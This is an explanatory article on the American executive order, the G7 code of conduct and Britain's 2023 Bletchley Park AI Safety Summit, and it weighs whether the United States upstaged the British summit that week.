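# American, G7 and British AI initiatives in the week of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit

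## What was announced between 26 October and 2 November 2023

The AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 was the first international summit on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The British government hosted it at Bletchley Park, the estate north of London where codebreakers worked during the Second World War, and invited governments, AI companies, academics and civil society groups. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, intended the summit to make Britain a leader in international work on AI risk.

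Other governments made large announcements in the same few days. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the leaders of the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Italy, Canada and Britain) published a code of conduct for companies that develop it. On 1 November, while the summit was in session, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI at the American embassy in London. The same day the United States announced an AI safety institute, six days after Sunak promised that Britain would set up the world's first. Before the summit opened, the BBC (2023) asked in *US announces 'strongest global action yet' on AI safety* whether Biden's order undermined it. American and British officials played down any tension, according to Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023).

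The summit dealt mainly with frontier AI, the British government's term for general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the time. The countries at the summit adopted much the same definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), and added some narrower systems with dangerous capabilities. They worried mainly that people might misuse such models, for instance in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, and that the models might act in ways their developers did not intend and could not control.

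### What Sunak wanted

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington. About a week earlier, hundreds of scientists and technology executives had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the participants would agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks, and would work towards a shared approach to reducing them.

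*UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (ITV, 2023) reported that Sunak also wanted a global AI regulator in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Five days later, he was due to tell technology leaders that he wanted Britain to be the intellectual and geographical home of AI regulation, according to *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (Alliance News, 2023).

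Sunak also had domestic reasons. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described a widespread view that he was trying to win back influence for Britain after Brexit and improve his own image before an election due by January 2025. Observers quoted no figures for this. He stated the economic motive openly, arguing in October that if Britain led the world in safe AI, it would attract more of the jobs and investment that the technology brings.

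Sunak needed American support for any of this, and he got a good deal of it on 8 June. At a joint news conference in the White House, transcribed in *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, Biden (2023) said that he was "looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall", meaning the effort to bring a group of nations together around a proposal for dealing with AI. Later in the same answer he said, a little more weakly, that Britain would "help lead".

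The White House's *The Atlantic Declaration* (2023), a joint economic statement issued the same day, was more careful still than the spoken remarks. In it, the United States welcomed the planned summit and promised to attend "at a high level". The passage on AI mentions work at the United Nations, the G7 and several other bodies, but not a global regulator in Britain. It also says that the United States was preparing a comprehensive approach of its own. Sunak therefore had a firm endorsement of his summit, but no promise that the United States would leave AI to him.

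### Two AI industries of unequal size

A reporter in Washington asked Sunak why other countries should listen to a "mid-size country" on AI. Sunak replied that only Britain and the United States had brought together the three leading developers of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He had met the heads of those companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind) in Downing Street that May. He said Britain was the natural place to lead the conversation.

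The British government ranked Britain third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China. The order was fair, but Britain was far behind both. Bloomberg News, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that British AI companies attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022. This was less than a third of the Chinese total and less than a tenth of the American one, so American companies must have attracted more than $44 billion.

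A few large deals can swing a year's investment total, and ownership matters at least as much as investment here. Nearly all the leading developers, or their parent companies, are under American law, which matters to any government that wants to give them orders. Of the three companies whose heads Sunak met in May, OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to Google.

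Britain could claim to be ahead in its government's own expertise on AI. Ministers had put £100 million into a Frontier AI Taskforce, a team of researchers inside government who studied the risks of the most capable models. Sunak said this was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. The leading companies had also agreed to give the government privileged access to their models, but this was voluntary and depended on their continued goodwill.

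### The week, day by day

**Thursday 26 October.** In a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, Sunak promised "the world's first AI Safety Institute" (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). Governments now use the term "safety institute" for a public body that tests AI models and develops ways of evaluating them. Sunak said that only the companies that built the models had so far tested them for safety. He also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He wanted the summit to produce an international statement on the nature of the risks and a global panel of experts to report on the science, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

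**Monday 30 October.** The G7's announcement came first, on 30 October Japan time. Its leaders issued a statement, a set of guiding principles and the code of conduct, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023). All three came from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7, including Britain, had begun in May under Japan's presidency. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G-7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders closed by saying they looked forward to the British summit.

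Biden signed his executive order that afternoon in Washington. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (Biden, 2023), he called it the most significant step any government had ever taken on AI safety and mentioned the code of conduct that the G7 had "just set out". The order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and it gave federal agencies a long list of tasks on matters from privacy to employment. The British taskforce published its second progress report the same day, as noted in *AI Orders and Summits and Forums, Oh My!* (Miller, 2023), a guide to the week, but the report attracted less notice than the order.

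On Tuesday 31 October, Harris travelled to London. In Washington that day, Biden was due to meet four senators from both parties who were working on AI legislation.

On **Wednesday 1 November**, the summit opened and the British government published the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of AI agreed by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), Sunak described the agreement as the work of many countries "under the UK's leadership". South Korea and France agreed to host the next meetings.

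At Bletchley Park that day, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo (2023), welcomed the British institute in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*. She then announced an American institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, and promised a formal partnership between the British and American institutes.

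Harris began speaking at the embassy at 1:43 p.m. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she argued that AI safety should cover harms that people already suffer as well as threats to humanity. She also announced the American institute, and said that 30 more countries had joined an American commitment on the responsible military use of AI and that ten charitable foundations had pledged an initial $200 million for AI work in the public interest.

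Harris joined the summit for its second day, Thursday 2 November. In his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that a group of governments and AI companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. The expert panel he had proposed a week earlier also went ahead, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair its first report.

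The UK institute opened on the same day. It was a permanent form of the Frontier AI Taskforce, with the same chair, Ian Hogarth, and it began with partnerships with the new American institute and the government of Singapore. Sunak called it a "global hub on AI safety" in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023). In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

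### How much legal force each document had

The week's main documents were an executive order, a voluntary code and an international declaration, which differ considerably in how binding they are.

An executive order is an instruction from an American president to federal agencies. The president issues it under powers that the Constitution and existing laws already confer, as Biden did with the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Agencies must follow it, but it cannot create new law, and it can place duties on private companies only where Congress has already authorised this by law. Biden therefore required AI developers to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents power over industry for national defence. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, welcomed the order but said that "all executive orders are limited in what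 they can do", as Miller reported, and that Congress now had to add legislation.

Executive orders are also easy to undo. Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, according to the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Later that month he issued another order directing officials to review the policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had based on the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025).

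The G7 leaders called on AI developers to commit to a voluntary code. The code itself imposes no legal duty on companies, either to sign up or to comply once they have. Any pressure to do so comes from governments, customers and the press.

The Bletchley Declaration is also non-binding. Although its parties are governments, signing it on Wednesday did not require them to change their policies. They "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities. They also accept that each country's approach may differ according to its circumstances and laws.

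A safety institute can test a model only if it has access to it, which can come from a legal requirement or from the developer's consent. After Sunak's speech of 26 October, ITPro Today observed that he had given few details of how the British institute would work, including whether companies would be legally required to submit their models.

Of these documents, only Biden's order could compel companies to act, and only within limits and for as long as a president chose to keep it. Nobody passed an AI law that week. The closest was the European Union's AI Act, which was still under negotiation in Brussels.

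### Three meanings of "upstaged"

It is easy to argue past one another about this week, because "upstaged" can refer to at least three kinds of loss.

Sunak wanted the world to watch Britain lead, but reporters writing about Biden's order or Harris's speech had less time and space for Bletchley Park. This loss of attention shows up in the coverage and may not last beyond the week.

Another is a loss of authority over rules, which depends on whose requirements the leading AI developers have to meet. In June Sunak had hoped for a global regulator in Britain, but by October he was arguing against early regulation. If developers had to meet American rules, those rules may not have displaced any British ones.

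Britain had planned to convene international talks on frontier AI and to host the leading institute for testing it, and it could also have lost that role to an American institute. The American institute might equally become a partner for the British one, with closer ties to the companies whose models both wanted to test.

The answers may differ. Britain could have lost a day's headlines but kept its role for years, or held a successful summit while Washington made the rules that mattered. For attention, authority and role alike, the right comparison is with a week in which Sunak held the same summit and the Americans and the G7 announced nothing. Britain might have come out of that week with more of any of the three, or the summit might have achieved less.

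## The case that Washington upstaged Britain

Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg News that the United States "definitely cut across the summit". He called the timing of its announcements "insensitive", because Sunak was trying to show the world that Britain was in the lead. Politico's Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt wrote on 1 November that "Kamala just showed Rishi who's boss", and described Harris's speech at the embassy as "a raw show of U.S. power". The Tech Oversight Project, an American advocacy group, reprinted their article in *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak's AI summit kicks off* (2024) and circulated it as praise for Harris when she was running for president.

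John Thornhill, writing in the Financial Times, expected Biden's order to prove "far more consequential" than the Bletchley Declaration, which he called "worthy but toothless". A few days after the summit, Nover argued in a GZERO Media article, *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, that Biden had stolen some of it. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, was harsher, saying that Biden "effectively pre-empted the summit" and that Washington did not see Britain as a relevant partner on AI rules.

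Together these writers make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Sunak held the summit so that the world would see Britain leading on AI safety.
2. The United States had most of the leading AI companies, and legal powers over them that Britain lacked.
3. The Biden administration used the audience that Sunak had gathered to present its own programme.
4. Attention and authority therefore moved from Britain to Washington.

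None of these writers makes the full case that Washington upstaged Britain, and several also thought the summit was a success. Thornhill wrote that it had "certainly succeeded" in its main goal of starting a global conversation about frontier AI, and Daniels and Manancourt called the declaration a diplomatic coup.

### What Britain wanted and what America had

Few people disputed that Sunak wanted to be a visible leader. Menon said in Bloomberg's *Sunak’s AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023), eleven days before the summit, that the event was "about Sunak appearing as a world leader". He also thought the United States and the European Union would settle the global approach to AI between themselves, because Britain was too small a market to do so alone. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, told Nover that Sunak needed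 the summit to "project success at home", where his polling was very poor. If Sunak wanted the summit to improve his image, a competing event could hurt him even if it didn't change what the delegates agreed.

Thornhill cited figures to show the American advantage. The United States had produced more than 70 per cent of the most cited AI research papers of the previous three years. Nine of the top ten research institutions in the field were American, and the tenth was DeepMind. Google, Meta and Microsoft had a combined market value of $5 trillion, more than double the $2.4 trillion of the hundred largest companies listed in Britain. Market value is a crude measure of influence over AI, since these companies also sell advertising and office software, but the gap would remain even if a good deal of their value were excluded.

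The imbalance extended to the summit's guest list, where 20 of the 40 companies and related organisations were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

Harris made the same point just before Biden signed the order. "It is American companies that lead the world in AI innovation," she said, adding that America could build global consensus as no other country could. She then flew to London. Thornhill commended her honesty but thought less of her diplomacy.

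### How the White House used the occasion

American officials were open about wanting to lead. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) presented the new measures as part of Harris's visit to Britain and said that they "demonstrate U.S. leadership on AI". Shortly before she spoke, her office sent reporters a background note saying that she would "re-assert US global leadership on AI" and make the case that American domestic policy was a model for the world. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, by Bilbassy-Charters (2023), the journalist travelling with her, reproduces the note in full.

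Her aides went further, telling Daniels and Manancourt that Harris wanted the American approach to be the blueprint for every country, including Britain. "You're picking up what we're putting down," one White House official told them.

The choice of venue also supports the charge. Harris spoke in London, some 50 miles from Bletchley Park, to allow for more press attention, according to Bloomberg News, and her team was pleased with the attention she got. Her speech lasted about 15 minutes and drew around 250 guests, among them the former prime minister Theresa May, technology executives and opposition politicians. The summit's organisers expected only about 100 people, but their guests were more important and included ministers, leading researchers and the heads of several of the main AI companies.

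MacAskill and Coulter (2023) reported for Reuters, in *US Vice President Harris calls for action*, that British executives and lawmakers had questioned the timing of the speech and suggested that Washington was trying to overshadow the summit. In an earlier Reuters story, MacAskill attributed the unease to some members of the governing Conservative Party. Two sources told Reuters that Harris had invited several research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy on Wednesday, which meant that some delegates might have to leave Bletchley Park early. Including the journey, they could have missed most of an afternoon of the two-day summit.

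Sachin Dev Duggal, founder of the London company Builder.ai and the only critic Reuters named, called it "a huge issue" and said it undermined the summit's main purpose. A source in Britain's technology department, which was hosting the summit, said the American "policy blitz" was not necessarily a bad thing, but added, "We would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early." This mild remark shows that the source thought the embassy event might draw some guests away. Reuters did not report how many left early, if any did.

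The technology site ITPro accused the United States of using the summit to "flog its own domestic AI agenda". ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* also described Britain doing the same. Halfway through the event, two companies announced new supercomputers that the British government was paying for, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, spoke of cementing Britain's place as a world leader in AI safety. Governments commonly save announcements for when the press is already paying attention, so the complaint against Washington has to be that it did this on a large enough scale to overshadow the host.

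### Who came to Bletchley Park

If attendance mattered, as Menon said, Sunak did poorly among the leaders of the largest democracies. Biden sent Harris. Olaf Scholz of Germany, Emmanuel Macron of France and Justin Trudeau of Canada also stayed away. Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only G7 national leader to join Sunak in person. Fumio Kishida of Japan and President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea took part by video, according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Green, 2023). Ursula von der Leyen came for the European Union and António Guterres for the United Nations. *Downing Street denies AI summit being snubbed by world leaders* (Wingate, 2023) reports that two days before the summit, Sunak's spokesman said the prime minister did not feel snubbed.

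Harris missed the first day. She was the last leader to arrive on the second, shortly before noon, and left about five hours later.

The leaders' absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bloomberg reported on 21 October that Biden, Scholz and Trudeau would not attend. That was nine days before Biden signed his order and eleven before Harris spoke, so the American announcements cannot have drawn them away. The war between Israel and Hamas, then two weeks old, was also keeping leaders occupied. Bloomberg's sources thought it would probably prevent Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, from attending, and it put von der Leyen's visit in doubt.

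Germany even sent a more senior politician than expected. Bloomberg had expected the digital minister to represent the country, but AFP's *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023) recorded that the vice-chancellor, Robert Habeck, stood in the leaders' photograph, next to the French economy minister, Bruno Le Maire. Whatever the reason for the change, the news from Washington did not stop Habeck from attending.

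Harris's absence from Bletchley Park on Wednesday is also weak evidence that Washington upstaged Britain. Donelan hosted that day's sessions, which were for companies and experts as well as ministers. Sunak himself did not arrive until Thursday, which he had reserved for a smaller group of governments and companies. He received Harris at Downing Street on Wednesday evening.

The guest list shows that a British prime minister could not get many heads of government to attend a summit on AI, which fits Menon's view of Britain's international influence. But the list would have been much the same if Biden had not signed his executive order that week.

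### Press coverage

Several of that week's remarks about Washington overshadowing the summit were forecasts. An Associated Press report, published in the Macau Daily Times as *Summit aims to tackle thorny issues around cutting-edge AI risks*, said Harris was "due to steal the focus" with her speech. Politico wrote beforehand that the speech "may overshadow Bletchley a bit", a remark the Columbia Journalism Review repeated. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures* said that Biden's order had "threatened to overshadow" the event. These remarks are good evidence of what reporters expected, but they do not measure the coverage readers got. Such expectations can influence coverage, since an editor who thinks the story is in London will send a reporter there.

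The White House's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision* listed four reports on the speech, from the Associated Press, the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and *The Hill*. Only the Associated Press headline mentioned the British summit. The White House picked the four to promote Harris and had little reason to include stories about Sunak, so the list is weak evidence that she upstaged him.

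There seems to be no published count that separates coverage of the summit from coverage of the American announcements. The closest is in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024), which collected 24,827 English-language articles published between January 2018 and 18 November 2023 and sorted them by topic. The study found that coverage rose around major policy discussions, but its "regulation and security" topic would cover both Biden's order and Sunak's summit. It also searched for the phrase "large language model" and the names of particular models, so it would have missed a report from Bletchley Park that used none of these terms.

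Even a better count of articles would not show whether Harris drew press attention away from Britain, because her visit may also have increased coverage of the summit. The Associated Press put Harris and the summit in the same story. An American newspaper that sent a reporter to London with the vice president may have printed more about Bletchley Park than it would have without her, or it may have given her space that would otherwise have gone to Sunak. To tell which happened, we would need to know what the newspapers would have printed if she had stayed at home.

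Sunak also faced competition from outside Washington. In *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks*, Stickings (2023) expected Elon Musk to outshine the politicians of every country. Musk was to hold a live conversation with Sunak on Thursday. When Harris spoke to reporters at the end of the summit, most of their questions concerned Gaza.

British television seems to have given Sunak much of what he wanted. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, an assessment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill described prime-time news dominated by driverless cars and possible cures for cancer. Gill thought this would have felt like a clear win in Downing Street, but conceded that America's "assertive positioning" before the summit could have made Britain look lightweight. Harris probably took some of Wednesday's coverage, since her staff had picked the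 venue partly to do so. It is unclear how much she took, or whether Sunak would otherwise have had it.

### Intent and authority

Most of the commentators who suspected a deliberate slight inferred it from the dates. Somewhat better evidence comes from officials, who told Daniels and Manancourt that Harris did not like to travel "empty handed" and had pressed colleagues to finish the order so that she could take it with her. One said that in June she had asked for a timetable. The order's arrival just before her trip was therefore not a coincidence.

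But the White House could have wanted something to announce at the summit without wanting to spoil it, and bringing new policies may even have been a compliment to the host. None of these reports quotes an American official who hoped to diminish Sunak, and British and American officials both said they had coordinated their plans. The New Statesman also pointed out that the United States had been moving towards more regulation "summit or no summit", citing its work on military AI in February and its talks with the European Union. The White House may have chosen the week with Harris's trip in mind, but it had reasons for the order that had nothing to do with Britain.

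The argument that authority moved to Washington assumes that the United States already had the companies and the legal powers, so it could not have taken them from Britain between Monday and Thursday. Britain also had no rules for Biden's order to displace. Sunak could lose only the impression that Britain might be in charge, and the order made that impression harder to maintain.

Critics who compared the documents had a stronger case. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that Biden's order, the G7 texts and the European Union's planned AI Act all contained "more substance than the Bletchley Declaration". The Lowy Institute likewise expected American and European rules to have more direct consequences. This is a serious criticism of Sunak's aim in June, when he wanted Britain to be the home of AI regulation. It matters less for the summit itself, because by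 October he was asking other governments for a shared statement of the risks, and they agreed to one.

Gill judged that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of global leadership, and doubted they would do so again. He expected that the voluntary arrangements under which companies let governments study their models could soon become legal requirements in the United States and Europe. If so, Britain would have to rely on American and European regulators for access that companies had been giving it voluntarily.

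## The case that the American and G7 announcements reinforced the summit

Sunak rejected the suggestion that Washington had upstaged him with the executive order. "I think actually the opposite," he said on Politico's Power Play podcast, according to an article reprinted by the Tech Oversight Project. He was pleased that the Americans had "taken this moment", while Britain was convening the summit, to publish the order and have Harris speak. British diplomats told the Guardian that the order had helped focus discussion at Bletchley Park.

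By October Sunak wanted other governments to treat frontier AI as a serious danger and to stop leaving developers to test their own models. Given those aims, he could count the American and G7 announcements as a success, even though some of them came before the summit began.

On Thursday the delegates reached an agreement on testing new models before release, though the BBC had wondered on Monday how much so many announcements would leave them to discuss. Sunak said the agreement built on the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and that the British and American decisions to set up safety institutes had made it possible.

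Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was the prime minister's representative for the summit, explained the agreement to MPs on 8 November. His account, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), shows how much the British relied on earlier American work. The organisers invited nine developers to the session, and all nine signed. Seven had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the other two were Mistral, a French start-up, and Elon Musk's company. Clifford conceded that in theory they could withdraw the next day. The reporting duty in Biden's order did have legal force, but the results went to Washington, not London.

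Clifford also said the order and the summit divided the dangers of frontier AI in much the same way, into misuse by people and loss of control over the models. Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, told the same hearing the order covered "a lot of the same ground" as the summit and the British government's policy paper on AI. If the two governments had described the risks differently, companies and other countries would have had to choose between them.

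### The summit as a deadline

A bolder version of the argument is that the summit caused, or at least hastened, some of the announcements. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, made this case in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He thought that reports of America upstaging the summit partly reflected Britain's pessimism about itself. A more optimistic country might have seen its own initiative "acting as a forcing function for the world's superpower", meaning that it compelled America to act.

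A summit can speed up policy by giving governments a deadline. A policy like Biden's order has to pass through many departments, and any of them can hold it up, usually without consequence. But when a senior politician is due to appear at a summit in front of foreign ministers and the press, her staff need to know what she will be able to announce, and they can demand a date from the slow departments. If several governments do this at once, they will publish a good deal of policy in the days around the summit. The crowded week may therefore be a sign that the deadline worked, although some commentators saw it as a snub.

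The summit certainly gave the British government a deadline. Mian told MPs that it had "set an important milestone" for the Frontier AI Taskforce, which wanted early findings ready in time. Taskforce researchers presented some at each of the roundtables, although much of the work had not yet been peer reviewed. Without the summit, they would probably have waited longer before presenting it.

The organisers also chose to meet again after six months instead of a year, with Bengio's scientific report due by then, because they expected much more powerful models the following summer and worried that international bodies would take too long. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) later credited the summits' early achievements partly to their "regular schedule". Bengio co-wrote that paper and his report was one of the achievements, so he was partly judging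 his own work.

The best American evidence is Harris's request in June for a timetable. A White House official told Politico that she had wanted the executive order finished "as fast as possible". The theory that the summit served as a deadline requires that someone hurried the work, and this account describes Harris doing so. However, the official was promoting her trip, and the request as the official described it did not mention the summit.

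### Telling a deadline from a coincidence

The order and the G7 code had their own timetables, and work on both was already under way when Sunak announced the summit. The summit therefore cannot be why either document existed. At most, it affected when they came out and perhaps some of their content.

The order's date is unlikely to have been a coincidence. Just under 30 weeks of the year remained when Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, so a White House choosing one at random would have had about a one in thirty chance of picking the week of the summit. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported on 25 October that the release was "timed just before" Harris's trip.

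But ruling out chance does not show that the summit acted as a deadline. The White House might have finished the order at its usual pace and then picked a week when the press would be paying attention to AI. In that case the summit provided an audience but did not speed up the policy. The dates alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because either would produce a burst of announcements in the same few days.

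Evidence about how the order was drafted could show whether the summit acted as a deadline. An internal timetable that scheduled the order for December until somebody noticed the summit would be strong evidence that it did. So would signs of haste, such as sections the drafters had meant to include but left for later. If the order was finished and then held for most of October, that would be evidence against a deadline. Nobody has published evidence of this kind that settles the matter, and the remark about Harris wanting the order quickly is only weak evidence for a deadline.

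The governments may also have all been responding to the same pressures. AI had improved quickly, the public was worried, and governments wanted to be seen acting. Biden had his own reasons to hurry. Axios noted that dozens of organisations and lawmakers had been pressing him for months to make federal agencies follow the White House's AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting the public. Congress was struggling to fund the government or even choose a speaker. These pressures would very likely have produced an executive order without the summit, though perhaps a few weeks later.

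There is less evidence that the summit sped up work on the G7 code. The leaders' statement mentioned the coming summit, which shows they had it in mind but not that they worked faster because of it.

### What the participants' praise is worth

Sunak praised the Americans repeatedly that week. On Wednesday he told Harris in Downing Street that her speech had been "incredibly significant", according to the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023). The UK government's *PM meeting with US Vice President Kamala Harris* (2023) reports that he also welcomed the new American institute. Green reported that he praised American policy again at Thursday's opening session, with Harris sitting beside him. At his closing press conference, according to Bloomberg News, he called the institute "a very welcome development" and said that close work between the two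 countries was what he had wanted from the summit.

His staff said much the same. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* reported that British officials did not see Harris's speech as overshadowing the summit, but she had not yet given it, so this was a prediction, as was some journalists' expectation that she would steal the show. After the speech, a Downing Street source told reporters, "It's all part of it," according to The Independent.

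Sunak's praise for the Americans is almost no evidence of what he thought of their announcements. He had asked for Biden's backing in June, the vice president was his guest, and a public complaint would have made him look weak and rude, so he would have praised them whether or not he was pleased. His claim that the testing agreement depended on the two institutes deserves more weight, because the agreement gave governments a job that somebody had to be equipped to do.

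Harris was also generous, but she was careful to credit Britain with hosting the summit and America with policy. As she left Bletchley Park she told reporters that Sunak had "shown great leadership in bringing us all together", according to the White House transcript. In the same remarks she said that Biden intended his order to "serve as a model for nations", and described American action, "potentially immodestly", as inspiring to other countries.

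One of her remarks is more helpful to Sunak. She said that the two institutes would collaborate as part of the work that followed "as a result of this convening". Politeness did not require her to credit the summit with anything so specific.

Clifford told MPs that when Raimondo announced the American institute, she gave "a full-throated endorsement" of British leadership and of the need for close collaboration. He was assessing a summit he had helped to run, but he was speaking on the record to a committee that could challenge him, two days before he left the job. Its chair, Greg Clark, did challenge the government's witnesses, arguing that Britain was already behind America on rules for present uses of AI. Raimondo's speech at Bletchley Park was also less one-sided than Clifford's description. Bloomberg News quoted her as saying that countries must cooperate on global problems but that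 "we will compete as nations".

The UK government collected statements from its partners for the launch of the British institute. Japan said that it appreciated "the UK's leadership in holding the AI Safety Summit". Germany was more reserved, writing that it was "interestedly taking notice" of the institute and looked forward to exploring ways to cooperate. Germany's reserve shows that praise was not quite automatic, so Japan's statement carries a little more weight.

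The diplomats who spoke to the Guardian made a more useful claim than any of these, because they described an effect on the talks. However, they were anonymous and worked for the host.

In 2026, when Sunak had less need to flatter the White House, he discussed the summit on "AI's Mythos Moment", an episode of the podcast *Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith*. He called Biden's early support for the summit, and the promise to send Harris, "a very helpful development". That is credible, but he was talking about American support for the event, not the executive order. He also said that the most important agreement at Bletchley Park was that governments would develop their own expertise in evaluating models. By this standard, an American institute was a victory for him. However, he chose the standard with hindsight, and he was talking to the president of Microsoft, which he now advises.

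### Outside assessments

Among outsiders, Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, made the strongest claim. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023), he wrote that the summit had "spurred other jurisdictions toward faster and potentially more comprehensive action". His examples were Biden's order, the G7 code, a new United Nations panel of experts, and the appointment of a first director at the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that four leading AI companies had founded.

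Cuéllar's only evidence of a causal link was that all of these happened around the time of the summit. He disclosed that Carnegie's staff had helped the British prepare the event, and he noted that one of the order's requirements matched a Carnegie recommendation. He also overstated China's involvement. He wrote that China had joined the commitment on testing models before release, but Clifford told MPs that the organisers had always meant to keep China out of that session. China did support the scientific report.

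Others shared Cuéllar's view that the summit's influence was widespread. *Global AI summit prompts flurry of activity on AI safety* (2023), by the law firm Linklaters, called the order the "most striking example" of the momentum that the summit had created. The Spectator's *Sunak's Bletchley Park gamble pays off* (2023) read Harris's boast about American companies as a riposte to Britain, but also as a testament to the summit's "galvanising effect". It added that the United States and the European Union were copying Britain's taskforce and institute. Copying would be better evidence of influence than timing alone. But a British official told Bloomberg News that Washington had disclosed its plans for an institute months earlier, well before Sunak announced his.

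Martin's version is more persuasive than these, partly because he was willing to criticise the host. He called Sunak's public interview with Musk a "silly decision", found the week's agreements thin on detail, and thought Harris had spoken about the risks a little more deftly than Sunak. He also pointed out that Britain had not won a contest to host the event, as cities do with the Olympics, and that without Sunak there would have been no summit. Still, he had spent years in British government, and although he offered the forcing function as a fairer description of the week, he did not show that anyone in Washington had felt pressure from the summit.

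Other observers saw two largely unconnected successes. Dev Saxena of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told Nover that Downing Street deserved credit for a great event, "but separately" the White House had produced the most detailed AI policy of any American administration. Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House, a London think tank, told the BBC that the order mentioned the British summit under a heading about advancing American leadership abroad. Even if the drafters had worked faster because of the summit, they did not see themselves as following Britain.

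Gill cited a Financial Times piece of 3 November headlined "America is a friend, it's not trying to 'upstage' the UK". This is probably right about American motives, but the United States could still have overshadowed the UK without intending to.

Gill himself thought Sunak's gamble had paid off. Two weeks earlier, he wrote, the summit's agreements would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes", and Clifford said almost the same to MPs. But Gill did not credit the American announcements with this success, and countries that had partly been humouring Britain could easily withdraw their support. He thought Britain should now try to keep an influential seat at the table rather than try to dominate it. Having helped to set the date of an American policy would be a real achievement for a country in that position, though Washington had little reason to give Britain credit for it.

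## Whether the announcements were timed with Britain or against it

Responding to the charge that Washington had upstaged Sunak, both governments said they had coordinated their plans. That doesn't settle the matter, because Washington could have told Britain about its announcements in advance and still intended to dominate the news with them. Deferring to Britain as host would have required Washington to give something up, for instance by signing the executive order a week later or having Harris speak at Bletchley Park.

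Published documents establish most of the dates. Clifford and Mian described the contacts between the two governments on the record. Almost everything known about motives comes from anonymous officials or from notes the White House wrote for reporters.

### The executive order

On 21 July 2023, six weeks after Sunak announced the summit, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to Biden. According to the White House's fact sheet that day, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration wanted these to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima AI Process, Britain's "leadership in hosting a Summit on AI Safety", and India's chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. The administration had also consulted 20 governments, including Britain's, about the commitments.

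In the same fact sheet the administration said it was developing an executive order, so the British government knew by July at the latest that one was coming. The White House had promised to fit the companies' commitments around the summit, but it made no such promise about the order and gave no date for it. In September Biden told his science advisers that he would take executive action "this fall".

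The Washington Post reported the exact date on 25 October in *White House to unveil sweeping AI executive order next week*. Four unnamed people familiar with the plan said the administration would release the order two days before the summit. The White House had sent invitations to the unveiling the previous night. The text was not yet final, and the sources warned that the timing could change.

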